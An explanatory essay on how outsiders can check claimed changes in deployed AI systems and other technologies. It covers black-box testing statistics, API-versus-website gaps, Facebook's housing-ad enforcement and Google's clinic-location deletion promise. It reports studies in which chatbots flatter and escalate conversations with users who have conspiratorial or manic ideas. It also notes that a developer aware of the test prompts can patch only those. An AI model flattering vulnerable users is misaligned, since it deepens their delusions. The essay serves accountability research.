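# Can outsiders verify that an AI developer really changed its deployment practices?

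## What is being checked: claimed changes, deployed systems and outside evidence

AI companies regularly announce that they have tightened a safety measure, begun to enforce a rule or changed how a system answers. A claimed change is a public statement like these, by a company or a state, that it now does something differently. Outsiders such as journalists, campaign groups, researchers, regulators and customers have to decide how far to believe it, and they can usually see only the finished product.

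Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot no longer recommends doses of prescription medicines. A journalist opens the app, asks how much of a certain sedative to take, and gets a refusal. The refusal is only weak evidence that the company has kept its word. The chatbot may have refused the same request a month earlier, in which case the developer may have changed nothing. It may still give the dose to someone who reaches it through another company's website, or to a user who says the label on the bottle is smudged. And an update next month may bring the old answers back. Checking the claim therefore involves four questions: did the developer change anything, did it make the change everywhere the system is offered, does the change work, and does it last? A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others, since a developer can install a real filter that catches little, and answers can improve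 for reasons unrelated to the announcement.

Ten attempts to check such claims follow. Five come from outside AI: Facebook's housing advertisements, Google's location records, Volkswagen's diesel recall, China's emissions of the banned gas CFC-11, and Microsoft's cloud services for Israeli military intelligence. The other five concern the chatbot Grok's editing of photographs, ChatGPT's answers on self-harm, unannounced model changes, the safety rules OpenAI has published for itself, and a risk report by Anthropic.

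### Claims precise enough to check

The idea of a verifiable claim entered the debate about AI largely through *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report with 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes. Developers were publishing ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to compare them with the companies' conduct. The report defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. Among its sample claims, a promise to follow stated rules on the use of data could be checked by someone with the right records, but a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests" could not, because it is hard to say what observation would contradict it. The report recommends ten mechanisms for making claims easier to check, including third-party audits, rewards for people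 who report flaws, and records that let an investigator trace what a system did. OpenAI, where Brundage and several of the co-authors worked, announced that it would look to adopt several of these mechanisms.

By this standard, the announcement about doses needs to be more precise before anyone can test it. It is unclear whether the change applies in every language and whether "no longer" means never or seldom.

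How outsiders can check a claim also depends on what the developer says it changed. A safeguard is a measure that stops or limits harmful output or use, such as a filter, a trained refusal or an age check. Claims about safeguards tend to be specific, and anyone with access to the system can try to get past the measure. A usage policy is the developer's set of rules on who may use its system and for what. Anyone can read a new clause that forbids clinics to use the chatbot for prescribing, but to learn whether the company enforces the clause by closing the accounts of clinics that break it, an outsider has to break the rule on purpose, find customers who broke it, or obtain the company's records.

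Claims about model behaviour concern tendencies, such as a chatbot flattering people less or sending them to a doctor more often, so a single answer is weak evidence. The checker needs a baseline, measured before the change, and a retest, which repeats the same test afterwards. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared two generations of ChatGPT in a similar way in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They graded every reply in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or manic ideas. On the ChatGPT website, the older model, GPT-4o, scored about three times as high as its successor, GPT-5, on flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one flattering remark per turn, so the results would support a claim of improvement but not a claim to have solved the problem.

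### The layers of a deployed system

The "chatbot" in the invented announcement consists of a trained model and the layers around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns text into a reply. Developers sell access to it through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model, often with fewer safeguards than the consumer app. The app adds a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions placed before the user's words. It may also use a router to choose which of several models will answer, and filters to block requests before they reach the model or replies before they reach the user. These layers can differ between surfaces, the places where people can reach the system, such as an app, a website, a social media account or the API.

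A developer can make the promised change in any of these layers, and the layer determines how widely the change applies. Training the model to refuse affects every product that uses that version of the model, while adding a line to an app's hidden instructions affects only that app. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for its Claude models, says that the company updates the instructions in its apps from time to time and that these updates do not apply to the API. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core instructions, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions it uses in other chats.

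In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much the surrounding layers matter. Between March and May 2026 they sent identical prompts to the APIs and websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, covering seven systems and nine standard tests. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 28.4 points higher through the API than on the website on a test that presents a quarrel from each side in turn and records whether the chatbot agrees with whoever is telling the story.

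The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the website by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly. In the five systems where they could try this, the average size of the accuracy gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Most of the gap must have another cause, which they could not identify from outside. Outsiders cannot see some of the nine layers they list at all, including the exact model version behind each surface, so part of the gap may come from different models under one name.

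A tester also cannot simply correct for the difference between the API and the website, because its direction varies by model. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as on the website, whereas GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. Gaps can also open over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots rate a pseudo-scientific claim, reports that one version of Grok gave the claim similar scores through the API and the website in November 2025, about 75 and 72. In another round of tests, the API still gave 75, while the website gave a mixture of zeros and low marks that averaged 5.5. The model identifier was the same on both surfaces.

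### Black-box and inside access

The journalist's account gives only black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Inside access means access to a company's non-public models, logs, documents or staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes finer distinctions. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and retrain it, grey-box access gives a limited view of its inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. This last kind is often the most useful for checking a claimed change, because a deployment log, unlike the weights, can show on what day a filter went live and on which surfaces.

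There is still a good case for black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum that any audit requires, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. A company's description of its filter may be wrong, but a tester who sees a dose on the screen knows that the system gave it. The paper also calls the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, given what Wang and colleagues measured, and holds at most for the surface the auditor tested.

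Casper and colleagues point out that a tester with only black-box access cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. The journalist's refusal may come from retraining, a hidden instruction or a list of drug names added to a filter, and it may look the same in each case. Casper and colleagues add that a developer that knows the test prompts can correct the answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying flaw.

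Inside access would settle many such doubts, but the company decides who gets it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers that do grant inside access usually do so under individual contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Even a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judge the upper two levels not yet feasible.

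### What test results can establish

One clear case of the chatbot giving a dose, on a surface and a date that the claim covers, refutes a claim that it can no longer do so. No number of refusals can prove the claim, since the next wording may succeed. If the developer says only that the chatbot rarely gives doses, a single failure doesn't refute the claim, and the question becomes how often it fails. The failure also has to be clear. A dose in milligrams is easy to recognise, but flattery is not. When two research assistants graded the same replies for Kirgis and colleagues, their scores for the individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41.

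If the chatbot refuses every test request, the journalist can still estimate an upper limit on how often it fails. Let p be the unknown share of requests on which it gives a dose. The chance that n independent tests all end in refusal is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence. That limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Sixty tests without a failure therefore leave a failure rate of up to about 5%, and the journalist would need about 3,000 to lower the limit to one in a thousand.

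Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial; *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. But if users ask a popular chatbot 100,000 questions about doses a day, a 5% failure rate would mean 5,000 failures a day, and sixty clean tests cannot rule that out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may look safe in a small trial and then give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They offer developers a method for forecasting such failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested.

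For a before-and-after comparison the relevant quantity is the difference between two proportions. Write p₁ for the share of failures in n₁ tests before the change and p₂ for the share in n₂ tests after it. The 95% interval for the true difference is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Suppose the chatbot gave a dose in 18 of 60 tests before the announcement and in 9 of 60 after it. The failure rate halved, from 30% to 15%, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.3 to 29.7 percentage points, which barely excludes zero. With 12 failures after the announcement instead of 9, the interval would include zero.

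*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using identical prompts in both tests and analysing the change prompt by prompt, which gives a more precise estimate for the same effort. If eight of the nine prompts that fail the retest also failed the first test, then ten prompts have improved and one has got worse, and the interval narrows to roughly 5 to 25 points. The simple formula breaks down when the retest has no failures, which is the result a developer would most like to report. The second term under the root becomes zero, as if the new failure rate were known exactly, although the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 5%. Other intervals exist for such counts, but none of them identifies why failures fell. A fall is evidence that something changed, and the announced measure is only one possible cause.

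Both calculations also need independent tests. Sixty prompts made by wording three questions twenty ways each may give little more information than three prompts. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

The more serious assumption is that the tests resemble real use. The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample from a larger population of requests, and its result holds only for that population. The journalist's prompts are not a random sample of what users type. One person wrote them, probably in one language, and sent each as the opening message of a new chat. If people who misuse sedatives tend to ask in the twentieth message of a long conversation about sleeplessness, the 5% ceiling does not apply to them. The bias can also run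 the other way, since a tester who works hard to trick the chatbot will find a higher failure rate than ordinary users meet. Medical reviewers face a similar problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask, whenever a trial reports no harm, how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. A partial remedy is output sampling, which means collecting what a system has produced for real users instead of prompting it oneself. This works where the output is public, as with images posted on a social network, but conversations about sedatives are private and the developer holds the logs.

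## Facebook's ban on discriminatory housing advertisements: repeated test purchases

The US Fair Housing Act prohibits publishing housing advertisements that indicate a preference based on race, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. Facebook sells advertising through a self-service portal, where advertisers upload text and a picture and choose an audience by including or excluding categories of users. In 2016 the categories included "ethnic affinities" for African American, Asian American and Hispanic people. Facebook did not ask members for their race and assigned the affinities based on the pages and posts they had liked.

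That October, reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, bought an advertisement that targeted people looking for a home and excluded everyone with one of the three affinities. Facebook approved it 15 minutes after they ordered it. A company manager told them that Facebook's policies already prohibited discriminatory targeting, and that advertisers could have innocent reasons to exclude a group, such as comparing an English campaign with a Spanish one. Facebook therefore had a usage policy but had not enforced it when selling the advertisement.

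ProPublica published its story on 28 October 2016. Two weeks later, Facebook promised in *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (Egan, 2016) to build tools that would detect advertisements for housing, employment or credit and automatically disable the use of ethnic affinities in them. It gave details on 8 February 2017 in a second statement with the same title (Facebook, 2017). Facebook would now reject any such advertisement that included or excluded one of the racial segments, which it had renamed "multicultural affinity" segments. Advertisers who used any other segment to advertise housing, jobs or credit would have to certify that they were complying with the law and with Facebook's policy.

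These promises were unusually good by the standard that Brundage and colleagues set for verifiable claims, since anyone who placed such an advertisement knew what should appear on the screen. But the rules applied only to advertisements that Facebook identified as offering housing, jobs or credit, and the company was just beginning to test the software that would identify them. If an advertisement got through, an outsider could not tell whether the rule was missing or the software had failed to recognise it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the act, had opened an inquiry after the first story but had closed it by November 2017.

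### The retest of November 2017

That month Facebook's general counsel told the Senate that the company was adding layers of review for sensitive categories. To check whether the housing problem remained, ProPublica repeated its 2016 purchase with the same targeting, which covered people in New York aged 18 to 65 who were house hunting and likely to move, but excluded the three affinity groups. Facebook approved the advertisement within minutes. The only changes the reporters could find in the portal were that the segments had been renamed and moved from "Demographics" to "Behaviors" in the menu.

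They then bought rental advertisements that excluded as many other protected groups as they could find, among them Jews, Christians, gay men, Spanish speakers, expatriates from Argentina, mothers of high-school children and people interested in wheelchair ramps. One purchase instead targeted the Brooklyn postcodes where most residents are white. Facebook approved every advertisement within three minutes, except one excluding people interested in Islam, which it approved after 22 minutes. The reporters never saw a certification screen.

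Ami Vora, a Facebook vice president, called this "a failure in our enforcement" and blamed a technical failure. She added that the system had flagged millions of other advertisements. That figure may well have been true, but nobody outside the company could check it. The purchases do provide a minimum failure rate for advertisements like these. If all of n independent tests fail, the lowest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n). ProPublica reported "dozens" of purchases in one article and "more than a dozen" in another. With 13 tests the minimum is about 79%, and with 24 it is about 88%.

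However, the assumption of independence is doubtful here, because the reporters placed the advertisements in the same short period for one fictional landlord, and a single fault could have let all of them through. In that case, the tests are little help in judging how the software had performed earlier, in May for example. Facebook soon became more critical of its own safeguards. In *Statement from Rob Goldman, Vice President, Ad Products*, Goldman (2017) conceded on 29 November that they "were not as comprehensive as they should have been", which sounds more like a gap in the design than a temporary fault.

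He announced that from 1 December 2017 no advertiser would be able to exclude a multicultural affinity segment, whatever the advertisement was for. Facebook's notice to software developers, *Removed Exclusion Targeting of Multicultural Affinity Segments for Ads* (2017), confirmed the removal on 12 December and extended it to other sensitive segments. The remedy no longer depended on software that recognised housing advertisements, and anyone with an advertising account could check it by opening the menu.

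### Strengths of the method, and an objection to it

A test purchase costs little, takes minutes and needs no more cooperation from the company than any customer gets. The result is also unambiguous because Facebook's own system issues the approval, so nobody has to grade the result, as they would when testing a chatbot for flattery. Since Facebook had promised to reject such advertisements, a single approval showed that the safeguard had failed at least once. The reporters could also use the 2016 purchase as a baseline and repeat it with the same settings.

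The two purchases did not match exactly. ProPublica added a clarification to its first story that the advertisement was not for housing itself, and Rankin (2016), in *Facebook Makes it Easy for Advertisers to Discriminate*, described it as an advertisement for a housing forum. The 2017 advertisement offered a fictional apartment for rent. The difference matters because Facebook's new rule depended on recognising an offer of housing. It makes the retest more damaging for the company, because Facebook approved an advertisement that was much more plainly for housing.

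Some readers objected that ProPublica had itself placed discriminatory advertisements, although the act forbids publishing them and the newsroom's own rules forbid impersonation. ProPublica replied that it had no other way to test the system and that it cancelled each advertisement on approval, so hardly anyone could have seen it. Its editor-in-chief, Stephen Engelberg, argued that the public interest in testing Facebook's promises outweighed the possible harm, and that buying an advertisement was far less deceptive than a reporter posing as someone else. The reply is persuasive about harm, because the advertised homes did not exist. ProPublica's claim that it had no other way is too strong, because investigators can also search for discriminatory advertisements placed by real businesses. But they may search for months without finding one, and they cannot repeat the same test a year later.

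According to ProPublica, investigators for Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, bought 20 more fake advertisements, all of which Facebook approved, and also found real ones that excluded protected groups. In 2018 Facebook signed a legally binding agreement with the state to stop letting advertisers exclude ethnic groups from advertisements for housing, jobs, credit, insurance or places open to the public. It said it would apply the changes nationwide. The agreement covered only categories that explicitly described a protected group. Advertisers could no longer exclude "wheelchair users", but they could still exclude people interested in "disability rights" and could still select by age and sex.

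Facebook closed part of this gap in 2019, when it settled a group of lawsuits by civil rights organisations. Advertisers had to declare when an advertisement concerned housing, jobs or credit, and the portal then removed age, sex and multicultural affinity from their targeting options. The next check, reported in 2020 by the technology newsroom The Markup, involved a real advertisement. A Wisconsin health care agency had advertised for care workers, excluding everyone over 54 and selecting people with an African American affinity. Facebook's own "Why am I seeing this ad" notice showed the targeting. Facebook took the advertisement down but would not say why its controls had missed it.

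A find like this is evidence of what a real employer did, which no test purchase can provide, but it doesn't show how often the controls fail. This one still had a larger effect than any earlier check. A week after The Markup's enquiry, Facebook abolished the multicultural affinity segments for all advertisers. The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020) reports that the company announced the change on a page for business customers, as part of an effort to "simplify and streamline" its targeting options.

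### Whom the algorithm selects

All these checks concerned the audience that an advertiser may choose, but Facebook also selects who within that audience sees the advertisement. Whenever it has a space to fill in someone's feed, it holds an auction among the advertisements whose audience includes that person. The winner depends partly on the bid and partly on a prediction of how the person will respond, so an advertiser who excludes nobody may still reach mostly men or mostly white people. ProPublica's reporters could not detect this with their purchases, because they cancelled the advertisements before Facebook had time to deliver them.

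Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, let their advertisements run, spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of them. For each comparison they used the same audience, budget and hours, so that only the content differed. Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people they reach, but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter rolls, which are public and record race. They uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas and 400,000 Black voters from other parts of the state. Facebook reports where it shows an advertisement, which allowed them to infer viewers' race from their area. They ran every housing advertisement a second time on a list with the areas swapped, in case tastes in houses differed by area. They could not assign a race to about a tenth of the audience, who saw the advertisements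 outside the chosen areas.

Advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience up to 90% male and 72% white. The audience was up to 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and up to 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Among the housing advertisements, the estimated Black share of the audience ranged from 51% for cheap houses to about 73% for luxury rentals.

The researchers tested whether users had caused the skew themselves by clicking on some advertisements and ignoring others. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square although the file still contained the picture. When the advertisements were targeted at all adult users in the United States, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% men for the "female" ones. Since no viewer could have told the pictures apart,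 the researchers could infer from an ordinary advertising account that Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and choosing the audience accordingly.

Campaign spending also contributed to the skew. With identical content, the cheapest campaigns reached more than 55% men and the most expensive fewer than 45%, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. Ali and colleagues measured only their own advertisements and cannot say how Facebook delivers housing advertisements in general. But their results mean that people might have missed housing advertisements because of their race even if Facebook had fully kept every promise it made from 2016 to 2019.

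### The 2022 settlement and its reviewer

The study appeared in April 2019, days after HUD sued Facebook over discrimination in housing advertisements. Facebook had responded that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system contributed to discrimination. The Justice Department took over the case and settled it in June 2022 with Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta. Meta admitted nothing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. It also had to change how it delivers housing advertisements.

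The result is the Variance Reduction System. While a housing advertisement is running, the system measures at intervals who has seen it and raises or lowers the bid for further users, so as to bring the audience closer to the one that was eligible. Suppose that eₘ is the share of a group among the eligible users, weighted by how many advertisements of any kind they saw in the past 30 days, and dₘ is the group's share of the showings of this advertisement. The settlement then measures the gap, which it calls variance, as

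½ × Σ |eₘ − dₘ|

where the sum runs over all groups. If men account for 50% of the eligible audience but only 40% of the showings, and women for 50% and 60%, the variance is 10%. One showing in ten would have to go to a man instead of a woman to close the gap.

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets, which set the share of housing advertisements that must stay below a given variance. The settlement placed Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026 and required an outside reviewer. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse, which the Justice Department approved and Meta pays. The figures below come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) and cover housing advertisements shown more than 1,000 times between May and August 2024.

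| Measure | Target | Meta's figure | Guidehouse's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and the figures from the reviewer, Guidehouse, agree with Meta's to the decimal. But Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, so if Meta had miscounted who saw the advertisements, the same error would appear in both sets of figures. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's procedures on an artificial dataset of its own.

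Outsiders can supply some of the missing evidence by repeating test purchases. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for a day each. They declared one advertisement in each pair to be for housing, which switches the system on. They advertised things like golf, a hair product and university courses, because leaving a real housing advertisement undeclared would have broken Meta's rules. In all 18 pairs for which they measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

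This is the best outside evidence that the system works, but it relies on an estimate that favours the system. Meta does not reveal the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements the system had adjusted. Even so, advertisements for golf and for a hair product are unlikely to have reached such similar audiences by chance.

Meta had also said that it was voluntarily extending the system to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement sets no targets. In the test, declaring an advertisement as one of these changed its audience much less than declaring it as housing. The hair-product advertisement reached an audience that was 60–65% Black when the researchers declared no category, 55–60% Black when they declared it as a job or credit advertisement, and 43–44% Black when they declared it as housing. One advertisement with three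 repetitions is weak evidence, but Guidehouse was not checking this claim at all.

Imana and colleagues found that the adjusted advertisements reached about 10% fewer people for the same money. They also criticise the targets for counting a small advertisement as much as a huge one. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all showings. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most showings unadjusted. The researchers have no evidence that Meta does this, but they recommend that the reviewer check.

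### Feeds and chats that users share

Facebook removed its affinity segments in 2020 but kept other interest categories that might serve the same purpose. A test purchase could show that these categories were available, but not whether real advertisers used them, and Facebook's public ad library did not include targeting information. For its 2021 investigation *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?*, The Markup paid a nationwide panel of Facebook users to share their news feeds automatically, including the advertisements. In the feeds from 16 March to 8 July, it found that companies and public agencies had targeted people interested in "African-American culture", often together with "Gospel music", "BET Awards" or historically Black colleges.

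None of these advertisements appeared to break civil rights law. The panel showed that advertisers could still target Black users after Facebook removed the official category, but not that anyone was using this to discriminate in housing or jobs. The lack of illegal advertisements in the panel is also only weak evidence that none existed, because a panel records only the advertisements Facebook shows its members.

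A panel also depends on the company tolerating it. Researchers at New York University ran a similar project with volunteers whose browsers copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook, along with the company's explanation of the targeting. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from its advertisement library. It argued that the software collected data without permission and endangered users' privacy, and it cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied publicly that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. The privacy concern had some basis, since a shared feed can contain material from people who never agreed to take part, but Facebook was deciding whether research about itself could continue.

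Test purchases would be easiest to apply to an AI developer's yes-or-no decisions about customers. If a company announces that it no longer lets clinics use its model for prescribing, testers could apply for API access as a fictional clinic, state the forbidden purpose and see whether the company accepts the application. They could submit the same application again a year later. To test safeguards that depend on the user, they could open pairs of accounts that differ only in the stated age or country and send the same prompts from both. The replies would vary more than Facebook's approvals did, so testers would need to send many prompts from each pair.

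Donated chat logs could show what real users ask, including requests late in a long conversation that a tester might never think of. If users still have chats from before the announcement, researchers could use them as a baseline even though nobody planned one, either by comparing the old answers with new ones or by sending the old messages again to see what has changed. But the donated chats may not be representative, because people whose conversations went badly wrong may be the least willing to share them, or the most eager. A log may also fail to record which model produced the answer.

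A developer could easily obstruct both test accounts and donated logs. It could demand proof of identity from new customers, which would stop the fictional clinic, or close test accounts for breaking its terms of use. Any legal limits on testing would be a further obstacle. It could also identify the testers and treat their accounts with special care. It could hinder log donation by blocking the browser software that copies chats and removing the function for downloading one's own history. Volunteers would then have to copy their conversations by hand, and researchers would find it harder to show that the copies were complete and genuine.

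## Google's promise to delete visits to abortion clinics: test trips with new phones

ProPublica's reporters could see whether Facebook had accepted an advertisement. A promise to delete data is harder to check, because the company holds the data and outsiders see only what it shows them. Google made such a promise on 1 July 2022, a week after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

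The promise concerned Location History, a setting that logs a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and shows the user a daily map of places and routes. It is off by default, but Google repeatedly prompts people to turn it on, and over 500 million have done so, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2022 Google kept these records on its own servers, and police could demand them with a geofence warrant, which covers every phone near a given place at a given time. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Campaigners feared that prosecutors in states with abortion bans would use the same records to find out who had visited a clinic.

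### What Google promised and what it left open

Google's *Protecting people's privacy on health topics* (2022) lists places that can be "particularly personal", including abortion clinics, fertility centres, domestic violence shelters and addiction treatment facilities. Google promised that if its systems "identify that someone has visited one of these places", it would "delete these entries from Location History soon after they visit". It said the change would take effect "in the coming weeks".

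Google's list of places ended with "and others", and the company did not explain how its systems would recognise a visit, what it meant by "soon", or whether it would keep backups. Accountable Tech, a US campaign group that had petitioned Google over location data before the ruling, and 15 partner organisations raised questions like these in an open letter to the company.

Google's promise also did not cover searches. A separate setting, Web & App Activity, is on by default and stores a user's searches, including those in Google Maps, for 18 months. If someone looked up a clinic and then drove there, the search could remain after Google deleted the record of the drive.

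### The test trips

Accountable Tech's *Post-Roe, Google’s Data Collection and Policies Could Endanger Those Seeking Abortions* (2022) describes a test trip by a staff member. On 17 August 2022 she set up an unused Android phone with a new Google account, so that no earlier activity could confuse the result, and accepted all the default settings. She travelled from Cleveland to Pittsburgh and the next day followed Google Maps from her hotel to a Planned Parenthood clinic. Thirty days later she logged into the account on a computer and found her search for the clinic still listed on the page where Google shows users their stored activity.

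This trip could not test the promise. Location History was off, so Google had no entry to delete, and the promise did not cover searches. So in October the group turned on Location History on another new phone and took it to two clinics in Los Angeles. Google recorded the first trip as a visit to the business next door, Manila Sunset, and the second as a visit to the neighbourhood, Highland Park. Neither entry named a clinic, but the maps still showed the routes in late November, when the report came out.

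Testers ran a third test in Washington on 24 March 2023 while an NBC News crew watched. They carried two iPhones and an Android phone with various settings, searched for "abortion clinic" and "Planned Parenthood", and drove to the clinic nearest the Capitol. According to Accountable Tech's *Despite Promises, Google Continues to Track and Retain Location Data* (2023), on 11 April the accounts still held the searches and a detailed record of the trip.

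Accountable Tech was campaigning against Google, so it matters that a journalist got similar results. Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* used Google Maps for directions to a dozen abortion clinics, medical centres and fertility specialists around California. MediaPost's *Watchdogs Petition FTC To Investigate Google Over Location Data* reports that he found in May 2023 that Google had kept a map of his movements for about half the visits. Google deleted two visits within 24 hours, after he had waited 15 minutes in each clinic's car park, but it kept another under the name of the coffee shop next door. The *Post* also ran tests in Florida. *Google found to inconsistently delete user abortion clinic location data*, a summary by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that some of the results followed no discernible pattern.

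In autumn 2023 Accountable Tech ran eight more tests with help from partners in Pennsylvania, Texas, Nevada, Florida, New York, Georgia and North Carolina. Its *As Google Rolls Out New Privacy Commitments*, published in January 2024, reports that in four of the tests the clinic's name was missing from the map but the route remained, and that the searches remained in all eight.

### From 60% to 50%

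Accountable Tech called the new result, about 50% retention, an improvement on its earlier research. Ten members of the U.S. Senate (2023) cited the earlier research in a letter to Google's chief executive, writing that the group had found that Google failed to delete the visit in "nearly 60 percent" of test cases. The report they cite describes only three trips to clinics and gives no percentage, so it is unclear how many tests the figure covers.

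The missing number hardly matters, because eight trips are too few to show a change of this size. If Google had changed nothing and the true rate had stayed at exactly 60%, eight trips would still have produced four or fewer retained routes about 41% of the time. Even if we treat the 60% as exact, the approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 45 percentage points to a rise of 25. Testers would need about 190 trips in each round for the interval around an observed ten-point drop to exclude zero.

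Taken alone, the finding that Google kept the route for four of eight trips is more informative. The 95% interval for the retention rate runs from about 16% to 84%, so if the trips were typical, Google was not close to erasing every trace of clinic visits. The four trips that left no route are weaker evidence that deletion worked, because phones sometimes fail to log a journey. Accountable Tech's reports describe no trips to ordinary places for comparison, so readers cannot tell how often a route would be missing even if Google had deleted nothing.

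### Why the promise is hard to refute

Three days after the *Post*'s story, Google added a note to its original announcement, explaining that it estimates a phone's position from sources such as GPS and Wi-Fi, which can be inaccurate indoors, underground or in a dense area. A visit to a general hospital "may persist", and so might a visit the user had added or confirmed by hand. Two of Fowler's retained visits were to hospitals, so they no longer counted as failures under the clarified promise. In January 2024 a spokesperson told MediaPost that Google was deleting particularly personal places whenever its systems identified them, and that claims to the contrary were "patently false or misguided".

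That reply is difficult to disprove. Let s be the share of clinic visits that Google's systems identify, and d the share of identified visits that Google then deletes. If it keeps all the others, the share of visits that remain on record is

r = 1 − s × d

Google promised to delete every clinic visit it identifies (d = 1), but testers can measure only the share of visits that are retained (r). A retention rate of 50% could mean that Google identified every visit and deleted half of them, which would break the promise, or that it identified half the visits and deleted all of those, which would keep it. Google would also keep the promise if it identified no visits and so deleted none.

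Some of the test results count against this defence. When the tester in Los Angeles opened the Highland Park entry, Google suggested Planned Parenthood as one of four places the user might have been, so its software had identified the clinic as a possible location. In the 2023 tests, four routes appeared without a clinic's name, and Google may have recognised the clinic and removed only the name. If so, it could not claim that it had failed to identify the visit, and the dispute would be about whether a route counts as one of "these entries". But the results are also consistent with the software having placed the phone at a neighbouring address.

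Comparison trips would help here too. If the same phones recorded nine out of ten visits to dentists under the right name, it would be hard to believe that Google's systems failed to identify half the visits to clinics. Google could still answer that it requires more certainty to delete a visit than to label one on a map. The senators asked Google for more conclusive information: the data it uses to identify a visit, a complete list of sensitive places and the time until deletion. They also asked it to commit to deletion within 24 hours and to an outside audit. Accountable Tech later accused Google of dodging questions from senators and others.

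The law offers another way around the problem. On 18 January 2024 Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. Their *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, Penalties, and Other Relief* (2024) argues that Google misled its users and violated a 2011 order that forbids it to misrepresent how it protects their data. Under the standard the complaint cites, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, and a company needs a "reasonable basis" for its claims. A reasonable consumer would probably take the announcement to mean that clinic visits usually disappear, so a poor detector would excuse Google much less than it does under the literal wording. The commission can also demand internal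 records, which would reveal s and d separately. There appears to be no public sign that the commission has acted on the complaint.

### Copies on the servers

Even perfect test results could not have shown whether Google had deleted all its copies of the data, which was the most important question. Testers looked at the page where Google shows users their own history. A route on that page proves that Google still has the data, but a route missing from it might remain in a backup, an internal log or another database. Police could seek that copy by serving a warrant on Google. The senators seem to have seen this gap, since they asked for deletion on Google's servers as well as on the user's device.

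Court files partly reveal what Google stores, because Google can only hand over data it has kept. If a prosecutor produced a Location History record of a clinic visit made months earlier, it would show that Google had not deleted the record. The absence of such a case would prove little, because few prosecutors may have asked for such records.

### Moving the records to the phone

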